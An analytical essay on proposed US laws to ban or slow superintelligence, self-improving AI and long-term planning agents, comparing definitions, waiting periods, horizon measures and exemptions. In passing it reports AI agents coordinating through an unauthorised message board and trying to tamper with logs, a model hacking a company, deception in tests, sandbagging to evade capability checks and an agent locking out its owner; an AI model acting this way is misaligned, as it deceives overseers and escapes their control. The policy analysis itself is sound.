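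Accounts differ on how the bill treats systems just short of superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign. A ban on systems able to deceive could cover many existing models, including OpenAI's o3, which sometimes withheld information from users in Apollo Research's tests, whereas a regulator could monitor any model for deception without banning it. Whether the list is a ban or a set of warning signs also matters for recursive self-improvement, which Casar has said the bill targets.

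Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that a bill in the United Kingdom also sought to ban superintelligent AI.

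### A ban that an agency can lift

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves. It would also forbid models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Stan, citing a CNBC report on Khanna's summary of the bill, says the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna had not introduced the bill when that account appeared on 29 September. If he does not introduce it before January, he will have to do so in the new Congress.

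A self-improvement project could go ahead only once general rules existed and an agency had then approved that particular project. Cohen would treat long-term planning agents in roughly the same way, relaxing his ban once researchers knew how to build safe ones. Lifting a permanent ban at that point would require a new statute, and legislators might not agree on one even if scientists agreed that safe agents could be built.

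The agency would license both the training and deployment of models, so it could stop a dangerous training run before it began. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

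Stan writes that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Unless these are only examples, the list is already too short because it omits Meta. MeriTalk reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company this year after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. A statute should describe the activity it restricts, since any list of companies will soon be out of date.

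The main difficulty with this kind of ban is deciding when to grant approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. Common Dreams reports that they were responding to Amodei's proposals, which they think could let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to Khanna's agency, and to the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill once its pause ends.

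An agency has to approve or refuse the first application it gets, even if I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is far off. If it relies on behavioural tests, it will often be using the weak evidence that the *Science* article warns about. If it instead refuses every application until someone finds stronger evidence, the conditional ban would work like a long one. Khanna could settle this in the bill by saying how sure the agency must be, and whether the developer must show that its system is safe or the agency must show that it is dangerous. The first rule would make approval rare for now, and the second would make it routine.

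Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has the opposite fear. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and expects large AI companies to write the rules themselves, because they can afford the lawyers. He has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they oversee. An agency that can approve or forbid a whole line of research would be a natural target for lobbying. A fixed waiting period leaves officials with fewer decisions for lobbyists to influence.

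### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow self-improvement but leave it legal. People would use the time to study a new model before it helped to build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait.

The waiting period is one of five principles in his outline for a federal law. Common Dreams describes the other four:

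- Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- Developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The last of these could restrain companies more than the waiting period does, but only if the thresholds are strict. A statute has to set those thresholds or say who will, though an outline can leave them open.

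In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for only enough delay to let risk prevention keep up, and expected progress to still seem fast.

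The concern about other countries has some force. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each waiting period delayed a US developer by the full 60 to 90 days and its Chinese rivals did not wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations of models. A three-year pause would eliminate it. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Both his bill and Khanna's direct the government to seek such an agreement.

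### How much a waiting period would slow things down

If building a new model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six successive generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Building takes time, so the real number would be smaller. The next table shows the maximum number of generations a year if each model must wait before starting work on its successor. The first column lists how long the work takes after the wait.

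| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait cuts the number of generations only from 2.0 to 1.4 a year if each takes six months to develop, but from 36.5 to 3.7 if AI shortens development to ten days. The rule would therefore have its greatest effect in the situation Amodei is worried about, when most of the work no longer depends on people.

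A waiting period would still allow AI development to accelerate a great deal. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Based on the figures in the table, he is right about the waiting period. If the time a developer needs to build each generation fell from 180 days to ten, the developer could go from two generations a year to nearly four with the longest wait, or to more than 36 without one. The rule would therefore prevent the most extreme acceleration but still permit a speed-up that Yoon already considers too dangerous.

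The table also exaggerates the delay by assuming that work on a successor cannot start until the new model is allowed to help. In practice, human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait, and the new model would join them later. A developer could legally run two series of models side by side and finish a new model every month, with each model helping only with the one due two months later. Each series would still produce no more than six models a year.

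More importantly, a waiting period does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Six generations would roughly triple research productivity if each raised it by 20%, but would multiply it by 64 if each doubled it. After the wait, a developer could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. A company limited to four generations a year would also have a good reason to make each improvement as large as possible, and large improvements are harder to check than small ones.

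Release dates are weak evidence of which companies the rule would affect. Anthropic released new models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, with gaps of 45, 39 and 21 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Because the gaps at both companies average less than 60 days, it may seem that a waiting period would have slowed both considerably.

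But releases don't necessarily correspond to generations of models, each used to build the next. A company may train a large and a small model at the same time and release them a month apart. It may release an improved version of an old model, or use a model internally for months before selling it. An inspector applying the rule would need to know when each model finished training and which earlier models were used to build it, and the company's announcements don't include either.

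Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is much less ambitious. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, ridicules it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI will reach a critical level six Claude generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough time for a legislature to react if it has already been paying attention.

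Häggström would reject the longer wait as well. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down only means that the car goes over the edge later. But slowing down is useful if it gives researchers time to find out where the edge is, so the value of a waiting period depends on what they can discover in 60 to 90 days. A serious examination might take longer. METR estimated that tracing the origin of the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack would take weeks or months, even after the researchers knew what had gone wrong.

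Anthropic has also tried another kind of delay that may be a better model for a law. Freedom Bunker reports that the company postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend). Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, whereas the proposed waiting period would end automatically unless an agency stepped in. A statute could combine the two by setting a minimum wait of 90 days and requiring an independent examiner to sign off before the developer goes ahead. That would be a licence with a minimum processing time, and it would bring back the problem of deciding how much assurance a passed examination provides.

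Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will back them. To test this, he suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities as chief executive, so a member of Congress could reasonably take up Bullock's suggestion in January. Casar has already responded that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

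### Exempting safety research

Anyone who restricts AI research must decide whether AI may still do safety research. The case for allowing it is strong. If people are struggling to understand the models they build, AI systems could help them catch up. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that, in an experiment, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. A ban that prevented such work could leave people with fewer defences against existing models.

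This result is encouraging but limited in scope. Reducing a known failure is a good task for an AI system because people can check whether it worked. Checking is much harder when nobody has noticed the failure, or when a model behaves well only during tests. An exemption would be most valuable for work on those problems, where people would also have the most trouble judging whether the AI had succeeded.

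The exemption in Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the aim of the research. As Häggström quotes it, the company will not use a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but safety work can go ahead. That may be good enough for a voluntary rule, but it would be hard to enforce as a law because the same experiment can serve both aims. If researchers stop an agent from falsely claiming that it has finished a task, the agent becomes both safer and more useful. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into successful products.

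A broad exemption for safety research would undo most of a ban on AI-led research. An AI system that can reduce a failure by changing how a model is trained can probably use similar skills to improve the model's coding. It would need the same chips and much of the same software. A company could therefore keep its automated research running by assigning it to safety. An inspector would have to read a very large number of experiments and decide what each was for, and the company's staff might sincerely describe almost all of them as safety work.

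A narrower exemption could allow AI systems to test and monitor existing models but require people to design any change to the way a new model is trained. Inspectors could check compliance more easily, because someone has to put each change into the training code. But this exemption might exclude the kind of work that Chen and colleagues reported, since reducing a failure often means changing the model. Another exemption could allow AI to develop such changes only if the repaired model does no better than the original on a fixed set of ability tests. That rule would block some useful repairs, and dishonest developers could evade it by training a model to do badly on the tests.

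The need for an exemption for safety research also depends on the form of the ban. A waiting period probably doesn't need one, because it restricts only the newest model. People and older models could still do as much safety research as they like, and people could still legally test the new model, since it would be the subject of the research and not the researcher. An exemption would only allow the new model to do safety research itself during the weeks when people are finding out whether they can trust it, which is when its findings would be least reliable. If only the newest model could do the work needed in an emergency, the agency could approve that use individually.

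A pause could last for years and would stop repairs as well as research. The Standard reported that the pause in the House bill covers modifying and fine-tuning advanced systems. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from retraining a model after finding that it helped people make a weapon. The new department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but the pause would begin before the department existed. The bill should allow developers to repair existing models from the first day if they report each repair to an agency that is already operating and keep the original model so that inspectors can compare the two.

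Specialised scientific models are easier to exempt. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Many specialised models would fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because they usually need much less training compute than general-purpose models. A hospital could also keep using such a model under any of the four proposals, as long as the model was not doing AI research or gaining the other prohibited abilities. But some of the medical benefits Amodei expects would come from general-purpose systems, and a pause would delay those benefits. Sponsors who promise both a pause and rapid medical progress should say which kind of system they expect to produce that progress.

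## Defining a long-term planning agent in law

A ban on long-term planning agents needs a definition that engineers can check before they start work and a court can apply afterwards. In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said his approach was to write the scientific definition into law and add measurable proxies for capability. The definition, as his interviewer read it out, covers an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

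Taken literally, the definition covers plenty of harmless software. A mining company may use a scheduling program to decide where to dig over the next thirty years. The program compares thousands of schedules and picks the one with the highest expected profit, so it meets every part of the definition, even though it can only print a schedule. The proposed ban would exempt it only because Cohen and colleagues limit the ban to "sufficiently capable" agents.

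### The parts of the definition

Someone has to decide whether a system meets each part of the definition. Cohen and colleagues leave the decision about capability to regulators, and the table shows who could plausibly make the other decisions.

| Part | Who would decide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed to" | Inspectors, then a court | Training tasks, reward code, internal plans |
| "Plans" | Inspectors | Records of the agent's reasoning and actions |
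| "Goal" | Inspectors | Rewards used in training, customers' instructions |
| "Long time horizon" | Congress or an agency, by setting a number | Length of the training tasks, discount factor |
| "Sufficiently capable" | The regulator | Resources used in training |

The words "designed to" are the easiest part of the definition to evade. Cohen wants to stop agents "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals", but once the law was in force, developers would say they had designed helpful assistants. An inspector could reply that a company which rewards a system for finishing month-long projects is designing it to pursue long-term goals. A statute could avoid this argument by covering any system that a developer "trains or configures" to pursue such goals, so that nobody has to prove the developer's purpose.

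The word "expects" is harder to apply. Anyone with a chess program's code can read the score it calculates for each line of play, but nobody can reliably point to the place in a language model where it compares two plans. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the government had not shown that the model expected anything. Alex Turner's objection to the reward theory would help the defence.

A law could define a long-term planning agent by how it was trained instead of by the model's expectations. It could forbid developers to train a system on rewards that depend on what happens long after each action. The training code and logs record those rewards, so an inspector would not have to determine the model's expectations.

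The customer usually supplies a general-purpose agent's goal. A bakery owner might ask for more profit, for example, while the developer has only trained the system to pursue whatever it is asked to do. The words "a given goal" seem to cover goals supplied by customers, but a statute should state this explicitly. Otherwise the developer could deny responsibility because the system had no goal when it was sold, and the owner could deny it because they didn't build the system.

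Cohen and colleagues would judge a system's capability by the resources used to build it. They would treat it as "dangerously capable" if its developer used "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", according to a passage that *AI Agents Should be Regulated* quotes. This fits their distrust of tests, because a system cannot hide how much computing power its developer used. Regulators would list the abilities an agent needs to escape human control, then estimate the resources and type of training that could produce them. The threshold remains open, and Congress would have to settle it. Cohen suggested in 2024 that the limit might be 10 to the power of "20 something" operations or "maybe 10 to the 30 something".

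### The exemption for imitation

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, such as a language model that has only learned to predict human text. He argues that an imitator's output is about as good as the behaviour it copies. Predicting the next word of an essay may take more ability than writing the essay did, because the model has to infer who the writer is and what such a person would say. But a model that predicts well still produces an essay of roughly human quality, so the extra ability doesn't make the essay better.

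He also accepted that a developer might bring out this hidden ability by retraining the imitator to pursue another objective. Frontier developers now do something similar when they follow text prediction with reinforcement learning. The model would qualify for Cohen's exemption after the first stage and could lose it during the second. Regulators therefore cannot rely on a single classification, since a fairly short round of extra training could turn an exempt model into a forbidden one.

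Some uses of reinforcement learning should not end the exemption. Developers made early chatbots more polite and helpful by having people rate single replies. Cohen called such models reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and a reply that is scored immediately involves hardly any long-term planning. Training an agent to run a software project for several days does involve long-term planning, so the law has to distinguish the two cases by the length of the time horizon.

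### Measuring the horizon

Suppose an agent that handles supplies for a chain of bakeries makes 10,000 tool calls to complete one job. A tool call is a request to another program, such as searching an email archive or placing an order. If each call takes 10 seconds, the job takes about 28 hours. A law that forbids horizons longer than 24 hours might or might not cover this agent, depending on how the law measures a horizon.

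Suppose the developer trained the agent with a discount factor γ of 0.999 per call. The weights on all its rewards then add up to:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

This number is called the effective horizon. The agent gives the future the same total weight as an agent that counts the next 1,000 calls (just under three hours) in full and ignores everything after them. When the agent starts work, a reward at the end of the job counts for less than 0.005% of its full value, so this training gives the agent almost no reason to prepare for the end.

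With no discount, the end of the job counts in full and the horizon is the whole 28 hours. A developer can get this result without specifying a discount factor by scoring only the finished job and giving every step equal credit for it.

A third possibility is to measure the horizon by the time a person would need to do the same job. If it would take a skilled buyer three working weeks, the horizon is 120 hours.

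| How the law measures the horizon | Length | Over a 24-hour limit? | Over a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, discount factor 0.999 per call | 2.8 hours | No | No |
| Clock time with no discount | 28 hours | Yes | No |
| Human working time | 120 hours | Yes | Yes |

The same agent is legal or illegal depending on which of the three measures the law uses, so developers would have a strong reason to train for that measure. Clock time is the weakest of the three. If better software cuts each call from 10 seconds to one, the job takes 2.8 hours and falls below both limits, though the agent does the same work.

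A limit on the number of calls would fail for a similar reason. The agent could finish the job in 1,000 calls by writing short scripts that each do the work of ten. With the discount factor still at 0.999 per call, its effective horizon would remain 1,000 calls, but those calls would now cover the entire job. The developer would have extended the agent's planning tenfold without changing the number an inspector checks.

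Human working time is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on the agent's speed. But someone has to estimate it, and a developer could divide the 120-hour job into twelve ten-hour jobs, with the agent leaving notes for itself between them. Rewarding each part separately would serve the law's purpose by giving the agent less reason to plan ahead. But if the reward for every part depended on how the whole job turned out, the agent would have as much reason to plan ahead as before.

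The most serious loophole is in how the reward is calculated. A developer could set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent is trained to maximize only the score for its current call. The developer could then calculate that score with a second model that predicts the bakeries' profit at the end of the year. The formal horizon would be one call, but training would reward each action for its expected effect over many months. Inspectors would miss this if they looked only at the discount factor.

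A workable definition would therefore consider how far in the future the rewarded results lie, as well as how much weight the agent is trained to give to later rewards. It could cover a system if either its effective horizon or the time a human would need for its training tasks exceeds a limit, and treat a predicted result like a real one. This would cover a larger number of harmless systems, such as the mining scheduler, but they would stay legal as long as they fell below the capability threshold.

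### Whether current agents are covered

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it had then. Those are hours of human work, not of the model's running time. The model might finish such a task much faster than a person, or fail at it quickly.

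Progress has been fast enough to overtake most limits that Congress might choose. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to more than 40 in less than six months. A law that defined "long" as a working week could be out of date before an agency had the staff to apply it.

The measurements can also change even when the models stay the same. METR's January estimates used a larger set of tasks and new testing software, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. If a law had relied on these figures, the new testing method alone could have made GPT-5 illegal.

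Equal increases in the time a task takes humans do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of ten minutes would separate systems of almost equal ability. A limit of several hours would better distinguish systems by ability.

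*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new results on abilities that matter for AI research. It describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

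Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to appear, so a model can have a long horizon in software and a short one in business strategy. A ban meant to prevent escape from human control should focus primarily on the skills an escape would need, such as hacking, which is mostly software work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the company's own records, estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 35%. These rates put the 50% horizon at only a few hours, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR had already found in another company's model. The difference probably reflects the tasks more than the models. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25%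 of the time at writing code for running finished models, so an average would depend heavily on which tasks the company counted.

Today's frontier agents probably fit most of the definition. Their developers train them to finish tasks that require many steps, and they make plans and pursue goals that users give them. The best of them qualify if "long" means a day of human work, but these measurements do not show that they qualify if it means years, as in the example of the bakery manager that plots to lock out its owner.

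The main reason to think that current models remain outside the ban is their limited capability. The *Science* article is mostly about agents that plan far better than people, and METR's results on judgement suggest that current models cannot do this. But the article's legal test depends only on whether a developer used enough resources to make dangerous abilities possible. A cautious regulator could conclude that the largest training runs already meet it. Members of Congress who copied the definition, intending to ban a future technology, might also ban products already on sale.

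If Congress wants to rely on measured horizons, it needs to name a public body to measure them by a set deadline. METR says its capacity is limited, so it may measure some models well after their release and skip others entirely. That is reasonable for a nonprofit, but a developer should not escape a criminal law because METR lacked the capacity to test its model.

### Long autonomous operation in the Hawley bill

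The Hawley bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, instead defines artificial superintelligence by three traits. The AI can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" and towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people in most domains, and it could change its own functions in ways that might get around human control.

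To count as superintelligent under the bill, a system must have all three traits or be easy to modify so that it does. An agent that planned brilliantly over years but knew only about shipping would not qualify, though it could be a long-term planning agent under Cohen's definition. Conversely, a very advanced imitator could count as superintelligent even if nobody had trained it to pursue long-term goals, because the bill's definition depends on what a system can do, not on how it chooses its actions.

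"Long stretches" is as vague as "long time horizon", but the vagueness does little harm here because the definition does not determine which developers must obey the law. Their duties depend on whether they use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Energy Department would use the definition of superintelligence to report to Congress on how close AI systems were to reaching it and what the government could do about it. Officials could discuss borderline cases in that report, but prosecutors enforcing a ban would have to decide whether each one was a crime, so a ban that used this wording would need numerical thresholds.

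The bill allows the Energy Secretary to propose a new definition of the systems that developers must submit for testing. The definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That protects companies from a sudden change, but it would be a poor way to update a horizon limit when METR's figure has been doubling about every four months.

### Counting autonomous actions

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, would avoid having to define planning by limiting the number of actions an agent may take before a person steps in, whatever the agent's goal and however its developer trained it. He argues that training compute is a poor measure of an agent's ability because much of that ability comes from computation during use. An agent that searches through thousands of possible plans before acting can do much better than the same model answering immediately.

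According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, limiting an agent's computation during use would not be enough. Several agents can share the work, and one agent can save its results for another. An agent can also learn from a long search, so that next time it finds the same plan with hardly any computation. An agent's actions are easier to observe, because its software records each one and an inspector can count them without knowing everything about the world the agent operates in.

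Osogami would raise the limit gradually. If experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries a very low risk, then a regulator may allow T actions. A developer would submit three things:

- a list of the actions that the agent may take on its own
- the maximum number in a row, with an explanation of how the developer counts them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 200 tool calls. The bakery agent would have to stop 49 times during its 10,000-call job, about once every 33 minutes. That would annoy the owner, but the agent would still be useful. At a limit of five calls, the agent would stop every 50 seconds, and the owner would gain little by using it instead of doing the ordering. Osogami says he intends his system to slow the growth of autonomy.

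The biggest weakness is that developers define what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignoring steps in the agent's reasoning. He expects developers to choose sensible definitions because they want their agents to do useful work. But they also want fewer interruptions, so they have a reason to make each action as large as possible. He gives generating a document as an example of a single action, but a document can be a program that sends 5,000 emails when another tool runs it. A regulator would need to define what counts as one action, at least for actions that start other programs.

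A limit on each agent's actions also does little to restrict a large group. With a limit of 200 each, the 1,200 or so agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack could still have taken 240,000 actions between them. Osogami would therefore add up the actions of agents that work together, using either a central controller or reports that the agents send each other. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The OpenAI agents cooperated through an unauthorised message board, so a count that relied on honest reports would have been least accurate for unauthorised cooperation like this, where the limit was most needed. The operators could instead have applied one limit to all the agents in the test, without having to find out which were cooperating.

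Shorter sequences also provide limited evidence, because an agent that is waiting for a good opportunity may take 199 harmless actions, or 199,000, before a harmful one. The limit on sequence length is still valuable because it gives a person regular chances to notice what the agent is doing. But the person has to understand the work well enough to object. They also have to keep paying attention, and somebody who approves the bakery agent's requests every 33 minutes will probably stop reading them by the second day.

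A limit on the number of actions would be a good operating rule to add to Cohen's ban, but a poor substitute for it. A developer could still train an extremely capable long-term planner and comply by making it pause every 200 calls. Anyone who stole the model could simply remove the limit.

### What developers could still build

A ban on long planning horizons would still allow agents that do long tasks without learning to plan for the final outcome. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a method for training such agents, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The agent gets a score immediately after each step. The score includes an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea for the future, but the agent gets no later reward if the step turns out well. The agent therefore learns to take steps the overseer approves of, while the overseer does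 the long-term thinking.

Suppose the bakery agent proposes buying a second oven. A person looks at the sales figures, decides the oven will pay for itself and gives the proposal a high score. The agent gains nothing from next year's profit, so its training gives it no reason to tamper with next year's accounts. It could still try to mislead the person scoring the current step, which is a smaller problem, but one that a law should not assume has disappeared.

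An agent trained with this method could work for 28 hours, or for a month, and still have an effective horizon of a single step. A ban based on running time would forbid it, but one based on training rewards would not. Lawmakers who want companies to adopt safer methods should therefore base the ban on training rewards.

They would also have to distinguish an overseer's approval from the loophole in which a second model predicts year-end profit. Both produce an immediate score based on a view of the future, but a person's approval reflects what that person understands, whereas a model trained on actual profits may reward a trick that nobody has noticed. The distinction is difficult to maintain in practice because human approval takes a lot of time. If an overseer spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 steps, a single practice run takes 83 hours of the overseer's time, and training may need thousands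 of runs. A developer would therefore want to train another model to imitate the overseers. The law could permit that as long as the imitating model learned only from people's judgements and never from later results.

The loss in performance may be a bigger drawback than the cost of wages. An agent that learns from approval cannot discover a strategy that its overseers fail to recognise as good. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) listed myopia and imitation among the possible solutions but said that they appear to unavoidably reduce what a system can do. He concluded that countries would need to coordinate, because a developer that accepted this loss would be competing with others that did not.

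In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would try to explain what it observes and answer questions about how likely something is. It would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. The bakery owner could ask whether a second oven is likely to pay for itself, but would have to order the oven personally. Restricting AI to such systems would rule out most of what companies now hope to sell as agents, but would still allow a great deal of scientific and medical work.

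Such a system would be legal under Cohen's definition only until somebody added the missing parts. A programmer could write a short script that uses it to estimate the success of a thousand business plans, picks the best and sends the orders. Together, the script and the model would produce plans and prefer those that best serve a long-term goal. The definition should therefore apply to the whole system, and the person who assembles it should be responsible even if somebody else trained the model.

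Cohen's third possible solution, pessimism, is more likely to fall under his own definition of a long-term planning agent. A pessimistic agent considers several plausible explanations of how the world works and judges each action by the worst result that any of them predicts. It might leave its owner in charge because one explanation predicts that taking over would end badly. But it still compares plans by their long-term results, so a capable one would be a long-term planning agent, and building it would be illegal. Pessimistic agents would be an early test of whether anyone has the legal power to relax the ban.

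## Defining prohibited self-improvement

A ban on self-improvement has to specify how much of the work AI may do, because AI already writes much of the code that companies use to build new models. ControlAI's plan would limit AI's share of the work. Most other proposals would allow AI to do any amount as long as people are involved, but they differ on what those people must do.

### The competing wordings

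The oldest of the main wordings comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Chinese and Western scientists agreed there on several red lines for AI, one of which was that people must explicitly approve, and assist with, any copying or improvement that an AI system does to itself. The scientists included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whose *Science* article with Cohen appeared the following month.

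| Wording | What it would forbid | What would keep the work legal |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | AI copying or improving itself, or creating new AI of similar or greater ability | Explicit human approval and assistance |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | AI having "a major role" in improving AI | The AI's role is minor |
| Casar, September 2026 | AI building more advanced versions of itself | Human input |
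| Khanna, September 2026 | Models recursively improving themselves, or changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Human involvement for the changes to objectives and controls, but unclear for self-improvement |

ControlAI would allow an AI system to write "trivial functions" or correct an engineer's typos, for example, but would prohibit a language model from training itself by adjusting its own parameters. The detailed rule applies only to what ControlAI calls found systems, which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. A language model is a found system because a training run produced its parameters, but a chess program made of hand-written rules is not.

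Casar has described his bill's target in two ways. On a press call, he said it was recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, he said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The second description refers to a model's capability rather than an activity at a company. If a model on sale today had that capability, the description could apply to it even if nobody had ever used it for research.

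Casar and Sanders seem to think such models exist, since they write in the same release that AI can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Khanna contradicts this in a remark reported by IANS, saying that nobody has the capability yet. A company's lawyers could therefore cite either statement.

Accounts of Khanna's own bill differ by one important word. Stan reports a ban on models that improve themselves *or* change their own objectives and controls, while Common Dreams describes AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives. If the ban covered only models that do both, a developer could legally let its AI build ever stronger successors as long as their objectives stayed the same. Both accounts rely on CNBC's report, so it won't be clear which wording is right until Khanna publishes the text.

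The part of Khanna's ban about objectives and controls depends little on a model's capability. Even a weak model would violate it by deleting the program that shuts it down. The rule on controls is one of the easier ones to apply, because shutdown and containment controls are ordinary software, and a developer can record every change to them. The rule on objectives is much harder to apply, because nobody knows how to find objectives among a model's parameters. The list also leaves out logs, which OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with during the Hugging Face attack. Employees who disabled logging would face criminal penalties under the bill, so Khanna could reasonably forbid models from doing so too.

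### Seven practices under each wording

Suppose a developer is using a finished model, A, to build a better one, B. The next table shows which of seven kinds of help from A each wording would allow. For Casar, the table uses the condition "without human input".

| What model A does | *A Narrow Path* | Khanna | Casar | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion: finishes lines as an engineer types | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
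| Reviewed AI-written code: writes whole programs, which an engineer checks | Probably banned | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Synthetic training data: writes text for B to learn from | Probably banned | Legal | Legal | Legal if people approve and assist |
| AI grading: scores B's answers during training | Probably banned | Unclear | Legal | Legal if people approve and assist |
| Automated search: looks for the best training settings | Banned | Legal | Legal | Legal if people approve and assist |
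| Supervised AI-led experiments: plans and runs research while people watch | Banned | Unclear | Legal | Legal if people approve and assist |
| Unaided training: builds B with no human help | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The wordings clearly lead to the same result only for code completion and unaided training. *A Narrow Path* would outlaw most practices between those two, while Casar's condition would allow all of them.

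ControlAI's distinction between minor and major help is hard to apply to code. One engineer might ask an AI for a complete training program and spend an hour checking it. Another might type a few words at a time and accept the AI's suggestion for the rest of every line. Both could end up with the same program, written almost entirely by the AI, but only the first would clearly have received major help. Engineers also use AI to write functions they could have written themselves more slowly. It is unclear from ControlAI's examples whether saving someone a week of typing counts as major help.

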